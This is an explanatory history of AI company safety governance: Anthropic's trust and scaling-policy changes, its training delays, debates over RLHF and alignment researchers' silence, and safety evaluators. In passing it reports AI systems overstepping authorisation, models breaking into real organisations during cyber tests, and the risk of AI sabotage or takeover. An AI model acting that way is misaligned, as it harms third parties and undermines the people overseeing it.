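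The trustees' expertise also matters. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The four had no obvious reason to do Anthropic favours, but none was known mainly for AI alignment research. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them what a new model could do.

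### A disagreement between the trust and the founders

Suppose Anthropic's board has seven seats and the trust fills four of them. The founders want to release a new model in March, but the trustees have seen the test results and want to wait until June.

The trustees cannot order the delay. They also cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, because their power is over the board. If they took their concerns to the four directors they elected, and two of those directors agreed with the founders, the board would vote five to two for release.

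The trust can now remove those two directors and elect two others. If the replacements share the trustees' view, the next vote will be four to three for delay. The same majority could replace Amodei if he refused to comply. The founders' 50.1% only counts towards electing the other three directors, so it does not help them here.

All of this takes time, but a company can release a model in an afternoon. The 2023 charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain important board decisions, but management might not regard a product release as one of them. Even with a week's notice, the trustees might still be interviewing replacements when the model came out.

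The founders could also fight back by asking employees to help them overrule the trust, or by threatening to leave. They would eventually lose their votes if they left. If fewer than three founders remained for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic would buy back the Class F share for nothing 450 days later. The trust would keep its majority of the board, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest. On paper, a walkout would strengthen the trust after about 18 months, but OpenAI's board gave in to its staff within five days.

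No such conflict has become public at Anthropic. The trust has more formal power than any of the Google bodies described earlier, and founders cannot vote its directors out as they could at an ordinary company. However, the trust has not yet openly used that power against the people who created it.

### The promise to pause

The trust influences who makes decisions at Anthropic, while the Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to settle in advance when the company would pause. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, before any other leading company had a frontier safety framework. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would be at ASL-3 and need much stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to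 pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic revised the policy several times over the next two years, and some changes made it more precise. In March 2025, for example, the company said it would add security before releasing a model that could help a moderately well-funded government programme develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

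Other changes loosened the policy. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. In May 2025, it released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had not fully kept the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy specified which abilities would trigger ASL-4. But the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and those were missing.

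The breach was small, since Anthropic did put the ASL-3 protections in place. It mattered mainly because few people noticed when the company removed the promise. Anthropic had described the change in a marked-up document on its website but not in the main list of revisions.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version relies on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

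To illustrate the difference, suppose Anthropic finishes testing a new model and finds that it could help a person with basic training make a biological weapon. The safeguards need another 13 weeks of work, and a rival will have an equally capable model in six weeks.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic waits 13 weeks, until the safeguards are ready, before releasing the model or training a more powerful one. The rival gets to market seven weeks earlier. Anthropic allowed itself an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and a competitor's product launch would not qualify.

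Under version 3.0, Anthropic first considers how far ahead it is. A six-week lead is probably not significant, so the promise to pause does not apply. Anthropic still has to report on the risk, and its managers may still decide to wait, but proceeding would no longer break a promise. If the rival were a year behind, Anthropic would be expected to delay.

The promise now applies when keeping it costs least.

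### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for the change, which is rare among the cases in this history. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief scientist, told TIME in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that stopping training would not have helped anyone. He did not think promises to act alone made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

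In the example above, a 13-week pause would have kept a dangerous capability off the market for only six weeks, because the rival would then have released it. Customers would have moved to a company that might be less careful. Anthropic would also have had less money for safety research and less influence over governments. By contrast, a company a year ahead can postpone the danger by waiting, so version 3.0 retains the promise for cases in which a pause does the most good.

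Holden Karnofsky had offered a more general defence of changing such policies before he joined Anthropic. His Carnegie Endowment article *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) compared companies' safety commitments to an early version of a product. He argued that nobody yet knew how to manage AI risks well, so companies should publish rough rules, try them, find the problems and revise. He thought critics should worry less about whether the rules were rigorous and more about how often companies improved them.

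That defence works well for the tests and thresholds, which were first attempts, but less well for the pause. Anthropic's founders already knew in 2023 that they had rivals. A promise to stop when safeguards aren't ready is only useful when there is pressure not to stop, and a close competitor is the most obvious source of that pressure. If the promise lapses in a close race, it doesn't apply in the situation that people who worried about AI companies had in mind.

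Version 3.0 also weakens the "race to the top", a strategy that needs Anthropic to make a sacrifice and show that it can survive, so that others have an example to follow. By 2026, all three leading American developers had added conditions about their competitors to their safety rules. If three companies with such conditions are within a few months of one another in development, none of them has promised to stop.

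80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes the same trap. Every week a company waits, its rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if they all think slowing down would be safer.

Chris Painter, of METR, raised a further worry about the new system, telling TIME that without clear thresholds the danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Readers of a risk report can object to its reasoning, but it is much harder for them to say that Anthropic has broken its word.

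Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. The company wrote the 2023 policy, judged its own models under it and could amend it. It is not known to have stopped a training run because of the policy. Still, the promise to pause gave employees and outsiders a definite standard to hold the company to, and Anthropic dropped it because of commercial competition. Kaplan's argument may be correct, but a company that simply did not want to lose money could make the same argument.

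### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The week version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic refused to give up a different restriction. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and it did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human involved. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use and gave Amodei until that Friday to agree.

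Amodei refused. Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That designation can keep military contractors from using a supplier, and the government normally reserves it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March.

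According to Parallax's *The Trust*, Anthropic kept two specific restrictions under pressure but remained willing to do other military work. That reading is more careful than taking the dispute as proof that Anthropic will not work with the military, as people sometimes do.

The contract's full value of $200 million is less than 1% of the revenue Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a much bigger risk, because many of Anthropic's corporate customers also sell to the government. The refusal brought some commercial benefit, as Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store that weekend. But Amodei could not have counted on that when he made the decision, and the government had threatened the company with serious harm.

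This is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up a lot for a principle, but weaker evidence about the company's safety institutions. The LTBT was designed to protect the company from investors, and this threat came from a government. The decision also seems to have been Amodei's, so it is hard to know what a different chief executive would have done under the same trust.

In the same week, Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use but not its promise to pause. The restrictions were easier to keep because they were simple and anyone could have seen Anthropic abandon them. Keeping them risked losing some customers but let Anthropic continue building better models. The promise to pause threatened its place among the leading companies, on which its whole strategy depends.

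### Delays before the listing

Anthropic did hold back one important model in 2026, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Amodei wrote that October that the company had kept it from general release between February and June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

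If his estimate is right, this was a larger sacrifice than any delay Google or OpenAI has disclosed. It also fits version 3.0 well, because Anthropic believed it was several months ahead and so could wait without falling behind and expect the delay to do some good.

Anthropic's next pause followed an accident in which its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the accident in July 2026. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a computer network, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. Models can learn bad habits there if the rewards are poorly designed, and they can do real damage if the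 simulation is unexpectedly connected to the internet.

Like OpenAI's August pause, this one followed an embarrassing failure that Anthropic had to fix in any case. Its other training continued.

In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down enough for safety research to catch up. His reasons, as summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had just shown what misbehaving systems could do. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

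Mowshowitz thought the prospectus that Anthropic filed a month later read differently. In his view, the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He also inferred that Anthropic would welcome outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He identified its central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

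Where Amodei's essays and the prospectus differ, the prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic had decided to do, because the law punishes false statements in a prospectus more severely than exaggerations in an essay. However, lawyers tend to make any company sound ordinary in a prospectus.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November under the symbol ANT. Ten days earlier, the company had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

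### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic was slowing down on its own. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic had made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

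Anthropic planned to use the time to protect its models against theft and make them behave more reliably. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that train new models, so Anthropic was giving up some capabilities research to do more safety work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

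Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Smaller research projects carried on, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

The other new measure was a waiting period. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to give people time to study a model before Anthropic uses it to build its successor. Amodei called this an experiment, and he wants Congress to require a much longer wait of every company.

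How much work Anthropic loses by waiting 14 days depends on how useful the new model is. If the new model would make its researchers 20% faster than the old one, they would have done the equivalent of 16.8 days' work in that time instead of 14, so Anthropic loses less than three days' work. If it would double their speed, Anthropic loses 14 days' work. The rule therefore slows research only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, and more as AI takes over the research, which is when Amodei thinks a wait will matter most.

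Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, gave the most detailed criticism. It argued that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. It also argued that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and that it decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The blog added that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, where it wrote that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

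That last point partly favours Anthropic. As the blog conceded, a false claim in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic also disclosed the delay to investors before they bought shares, when it might have expected bad news to lower the price. The shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, but an index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

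Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where, as Amodei wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Google also kept releasing models, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted.

The announcement goes further than version 3.0 in that Anthropic delayed its own training while its closest rivals continued. Nine months earlier, it had removed its promise to do this. About a month before the delay, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

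The new measures do not restore the promise, though. In the earlier example, the 2023 policy required Anthropic to wait 13 weeks for its safeguards, which the new measures do not require. The training delay covers one model, and the 14-day rule covers only research on later models, so Anthropic could follow both and still release the dangerous model to customers before finishing the safeguards.

Amodei also promised in the essay to stop if Anthropic could no longer build AI safely. He otherwise considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Amodei would know when to stop. Anthropic had tried to answer that question in its 2023 policy. The policy's thresholds were crude, but Anthropic wrote them down before it knew what it would lose by stopping.

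Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be a harder test than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would be falling further behind Google while public shareholders watched the share price every day.

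## What alignment researchers worked on and what they said in public

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, so the rule only works if people can tell that research from work that makes models more capable. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers lost that distinction years ago. He traces ChatGPT and its first rivals to projects that safety-minded people started and often defended as safety work.

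Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, which he says he left mainly because Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team dissolved. His August 2026 essay is about two informal norms among safety researchers. Researchers were expected to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and to criticise AI companies openly, including their own employers. No contract or committee enforced either norm, so someone who broke one risked only the disapproval of colleagues, many of whom worked for the same few companies.

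### How RLHF works

A language model trained on internet text learns to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people usually recognise one when they see it, so RLHF uses their judgements to train the model.

In the usual version, people first write sample answers and engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer. From these choices the engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

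P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, the language model answers new questions while a training algorithm adjusts it to raise its scores. Engineers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce answers that score well but read badly.

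RLHF depends on people being able to judge the answers. Most people can judge a summary of a news story, but few could tell whether 10,000 lines of code contain a hidden flaw. By about 2018 alignment researchers had three proposals for getting past this limit, which they called scalable oversight. Paul Christiano wanted to combine many AI assistants, each safe on its own, into a more capable system. Geoffrey Irving suggested having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Jan Leike proposed training AIs to help people evaluate other AIs. The researchers justified RLHF as the first step towards these schemes.

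### From RLHF to ChatGPT

Ngo says the later steps mostly never happened. OpenAI's researchers moved from simple simulated tasks to language models, and in 2022 they released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. He thinks a person who cared only about capabilities would have done little differently in this series of papers.

Dario Amodei led the push to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company and Irving supported it.

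By 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up might be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined. A commenter on Ngo's essay who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling everyone involved that the argument was bad. Ngo writes that a researcher from that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", and that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

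DeepMind's few believers in AGI mostly expected it to come from agents acting in virtual worlds, until Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The paper's title presented it as a way to improve alignment. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

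In its first paper, Anthropic tried to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Ngo points out that no such assistant existed to be made safer. Anthropic was inventing one to have something to align, and helpfulness is also what customers pay for. He also dislikes the "harmless" part, because the early examples mostly concerned offensive or biased speech, which he regards as politics. Anthropic later replaced some human raters with AI ones. Ngo thinks this took the company further from any principled way for people to check what a model is doing.

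Much of this history comes from Ngo's memory and from private conversations, and he often describes it as his understanding or recollection. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which predict how much models improve as they grow, but had to withdraw the charge after a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had kept the work private for about six months. The outline doesn't depend on memory, though, because the papers are public and state their aims.

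Hao, writing from outside the movement, also found in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI used safety to justify building stronger models. The company argued that AGI was coming anyway, so it had to practise on AGI's predecessors. But Hao thinks that only OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's skill at raising money, could have produced the enormous models and the race to build them. Ngo disagrees, arguing that computing was getting cheaper and somebody else would eventually have built large language models.

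That concession weakens his case. If the technology was coming anyway, alignment researchers changed when it arrived and who built it. One commenter estimated the acceleration at two to four years at most but didn't show how he reached that figure.

### Whether RLHF made the difference

Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions of this to fail in important ways, for instance when people could not judge the consequences of an action. He also denied that progress on RLHF automatically meant progress on alignment.

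He did not think RLHF had mattered much commercially. He wrote that training a model to imitate good sample answers worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it that way.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that effect to RLHF.

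Another participant in the discussion doubted that RLHF had needed the alignment researchers. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning, and the participant thought he would have tried RLHF or something equally good without them. But Schulman had also co-written an early paper on AI safety, so it is hard to say whether he counts as an alignment researcher himself.

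Ngo cites a result from InstructGPT against Christiano. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that engineers had already trained the larger model on sample answers. If Ngo were right about that, learning from ratings would have beaten imitation by a huge margin, and Christiano would be wrong.

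The bracketed note appears to be a mistake. The main comparison in the InstructGPT paper is between ordinary GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which was also trained on sample answers and ratings. The result shows that human guidance could outweigh a hundredfold difference in size. Because InstructGPT learned from both kinds of guidance, the result doesn't show which kind caused the improvement, which is what Christiano and his critics disagree about.

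Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also pointed out that engineers had trained the small model on the preferences of the company's own raters, so it may have learned their particular tastes. Ngo first replied that this changed little, but when another commenter pressed him, he accepted that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". His one other piece of evidence is the early Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which he says had no RLHF and often produced unhinged answers. One product's bad behavior can have many causes, but this example does suggest that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant to use.

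### The overhang argument

Some alignment researchers had a reason to welcome faster progress. Suppose the computing power available for training a model doubles every year, whatever AI companies do, because chips keep improving. Companies that start scaling up now will build a new generation of models each year and use 16 times as much computing power after four years. If they all wait four years instead, the first company to start can increase its computing power sixteenfold at once. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. A sudden jump would leave governments and safety researchers little time to study the models in between.

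Christiano applied this reasoning to his own work on RLHF, arguing that if researchers avoided it, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. He also thought it would be much safer to reach transformative AI when a training run cost $10 billion than when it cost $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to increase suddenly.

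Ngo replies that the pace of hardware growth is not fixed. In the example, ChatGPT attracts investors, who pay for more chips. If computing power then quadruples each year, companies reach the sixteenfold increase in two years, and after four years they have 256 times as much as at the start. He also noticed that people working on algorithms, investment or visas for AI researchers each defended speeding up their own input and assumed that something else would hold progress back. That assumption fails if people in the movement are speeding up every input.

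Ngo recalls Altman also arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware that was supposed to be the danger. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind, but it is hard to see how he could have held both views at once.

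Defenders of the overhang argument say Ngo has misread it. One wrote that everyone always knew faster work would bring powerful AI sooner, and that the benefit was supposed to come afterwards. If AI systems start to automate AI research when the world has fewer chips, each further step takes longer, and people have more months with models that are nearly dangerous. This answers Ngo's point that software might soon improve itself without new hardware, since even that process runs faster on more chips.

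It does not answer his point about investment. The same defender conceded that impressive AI might attract enough hardware investment to undermine the argument. That is a large concession, given how much Anthropic alone had committed to computing by the autumn of 2026. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of the work Ngo attacks, also thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

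### What might have happened otherwise

Marks gave the most substantial reply to Ngo. He admitted that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, and that he ought to change course if those choices turned out badly, but he wasn't convinced they had.

He thinks alignment research will nearly always help to sell AI, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. A model that ignores its instructions, for example, is both unsafe and annoying. Safety research is therefore not necessarily a mistake just because it made money. He also defends starting with RLHF as ordinary scientific practice. If a researcher skips RLHF and gets good results with debate, she can't tell whether the debate helped or whether the model just benefited from the human ratings that debate also uses.

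Marks also thinks things could have gone worse. People can still monitor much of a model's chain of thought, and current models mostly don't cause the damage they could. He credits part of this to researchers' decision to build AI from language models. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than he expected but attributes most of this to luck.

Another commenter made a harsher argument than Ngo's, that safety work which helps to sell products is probably worse than useless unless somebody can give a specific reason why not. The commenter reasoned that companies will fix obvious faults anyway, because customers and politicians complain. If safety researchers fix them early, the next model arrives sooner, and the world has no more time than before to work on the faults that nobody notices. One reply was that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough for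 the world to stop and wait. In that case, companies will not automatically take as much time as the problem needs, and extra safety work is still useful.

Ngo accepts that nobody can reliably calculate what would have happened without the alignment researchers. He mainly accuses many of them of dishonesty, because he thinks they wanted money, prestige or a part in something important and then found safety arguments for what they already wanted to do. He proposes that people treat any appeal to a hard-to-check counterfactual as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity. A commenter objected that this rule would exclude too many good plans along with the bad ones.

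Motives are hard to establish, and some facts count against Ngo's account of them. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research. Ngo answered that a few years at a leading company bring most of the benefits, so leaving afterwards is not very surprising. But his account then fits people who leave as well as people who stay, so it does not explain much.

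Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic figures in the movement, had publicly praised a follow-up paper in which OpenAI used RLHF to train models to write summaries. He later said he liked it because the researchers had predicted that the method would fail under too much optimization pressure and then measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it made him slightly more inclined to think RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

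Ngo has better evidence about incentives than about motives. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies alignment, wrote that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their reasoning. The group published none of them and continued its theoretical research. It got almost no credit for this, and for some years it struggled to raise money and keep staff. Kulveit thinks a group that pursued those ideas might have become larger, richer and more famous. Companies can reward researchers for improving a chatbot, but nobody has a budget to reward them for deciding not to write a paper.

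The same dispute now concerns the plan by Anthropic and others to have AI systems do alignment research. Ngo expects this to speed up capabilities research as well, since the skills are so similar. Marks describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI must be safe enough not to take over or sabotage the work, and useful enough to help make the next generation safe. Ngo objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a given generation is to failing, so a company could believe the plan was working until it failed.

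### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by their results on a safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and about zero if they are unrelated.

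A co-author of the study wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that about half of the safety tests correlated highly with general capability. These included tests of how well models match human preferences, which is what RLHF trains them to do. A company can report safety progress on such a test simply by releasing a more capable model. The study recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test also publish its correlation with capability.

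When scores on a safety test correlate highly with capability, researchers cannot use the test to distinguish safety progress from gains in capability, so it is a poor reason for funding a separate safety team. The test can still be useful, because capable models may really be more truthful and people may want to know by how much. The correlation also does not show that safety research caused the gains in capability.

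The other half of the tests matter just as much, because they suggest that some kinds of safety do not improve automatically as models get better. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld partly because it overstepped its authorisation, is a practical example. The study's figures are from 2024, and another commenter asked its author for results on the models of 2025 and 2026. Those results would show whether companies' favourite safety tests have become better at measuring something besides capability.

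### Why researchers rarely criticised companies

Ngo found only a handful of public discussions from before ChatGPT about whether the alignment community should criticise AI companies. One was a post by the researcher Adam Shimi. When Ngo reread it for his essay, he found he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and says the reminder horrified him. This is some of the most credible testimony in the essay, because people seldom invent evidence against themselves.

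Ngo also looked for public criticism that Christiano made of OpenAI while working there, and found only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo says that he and most of his colleagues did no better, and that he singles out Christiano because Christiano was the most influential. Their silence mattered because outsiders trusted them. When a careful thinker joined OpenAI and didn't criticize it publicly, people took his presence as a recommendation of the company's whole strategy.

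A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism and turn the conversation to health or climate. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal lobbying. The commenter blamed middle managers who feared bad publicity, not the people at the top. At OpenAI, exit agreements kept many former employees from speaking out until May 2024.

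*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, puts less weight on individual courage. It argues that the high cost of each new model was making AI companies like any other technology business, and that a company that needs around $100 billion has to look normal to traditional investors. Vocal researchers at a young company "have their say until they just can't anymore". The essay still advises them to stay, arguing that making ChatGPT somewhat safer does more good than making a perfectly safe system that nobody uses.

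Ngo's explanation is compatible with this one. Investors gave companies a reason to discourage criticism, and employees' fear and ambition made that easy. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is cowardice, a few brave people could change the norm by setting an example. That won't work if the problem is the cost of computing power, because brave people will keep losing their influence and the next group of employees will face the same pressure.

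Some researchers also stay quiet on principle. Marks decided to write in public about technical subjects he knows well and not to denounce or promote groups, so that readers can take his words at face value. This policy is reasonable for one scientist, but if every expert inside a company adopted it, the public would hear criticism only from people who knew less.

Critics can also gain from speaking out. One commenter told Ngo that his contrarian essays had probably earned him more respect than his job at OpenAI had. Kulveit noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, the movement's most admired critic, got his audience by joining OpenAI and then leaving. Someone with better foresight would not have joined, and would have remained almost unknown as a result.

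### Open letters and a resignation

Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked companies for four commitments:

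1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
2. to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to punish anyone who goes public after other channels have failed.

The signatures illustrated the problem, since all four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Hilton and William Saunders, two of the former employees who signed by name, had broken Ngo's first norm by working on WebGPT, but they were early to defend the second.

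In July 2026, two years after employees had asked for the right to warn, staff at several AI companies used it by signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter based on Jasmine Wang's idea of pacing AI development. By September, Amodei had written an essay with almost the same title, and other company heads had also called for pacing. The letter may have influenced them, although the break-in at Hugging Face had given them separate reasons to support it.

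A letter like this is easier to sign than a complaint about one's employer because it asks the whole industry to slow down. It accuses no particular company, and an executive can agree with it without admitting fault. It still did not protect Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October for reasons she disputes.

In his August essay, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start building the most advanced models, which he understood it had once meant to avoid. The following month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit with a warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which meant giving up shares. Unlike an essay or an open letter, his resignation had a definite financial cost, which may have been high because Anthropic was about to list its shares.

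It is unclear whether Coxon did more good by leaving than he would have by staying. A few weeks earlier, a commenter who favours working at AI companies had argued that the people who build AI need to be afraid of it. If everyone who fears it resigns, the work passes to people who don't. Ngo would answer that fear is of little use in an employee who never acts on it. Coxon's warning drew worldwide attention in September, but Anthropic released two new models in November.

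## Independent research groups, evaluators and their funders

Someone who leaves an AI company over safety, as Coxon did, can keep working on it at one of the small organisations that test AI models or research their risks. These groups do not report to a company's managers. But most depend on donations, often from people who made their money in technology, and they can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. They also recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the companies.

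### Two losses that no AI company caused

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the FTX Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. In November FTX could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits, because it had secretly passed their money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

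Some groups lost money they had already planned to spend. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, said it would return a $1.25 million grant, saying the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Bankman-Fried had become one of the field's largest donors within months, and his fortune depended on one company, so the field was badly exposed.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024 for a different reason. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Nick Bostrom, the director, called this "death by bureaucracy". Anders Sandberg, who had worked there for many years, conceded in the institute's final report that it had put too little effort into university politics. Oxford said only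 that it regularly reviews how it organises research.

The freeze came more than two years before Bostrom apologised, in January 2023, for a racist email from the 1990s. The email therefore cannot have started the trouble, as some people claim, though it may have made a settlement harder. Lack of money was not the cause either, as Open Philanthropy had promised the institute about £13 million in 2018.

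### Who pays METR and what it gets to see

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. METR has always had social ties to the companies, but it has stricter rules about money than most groups in the field.

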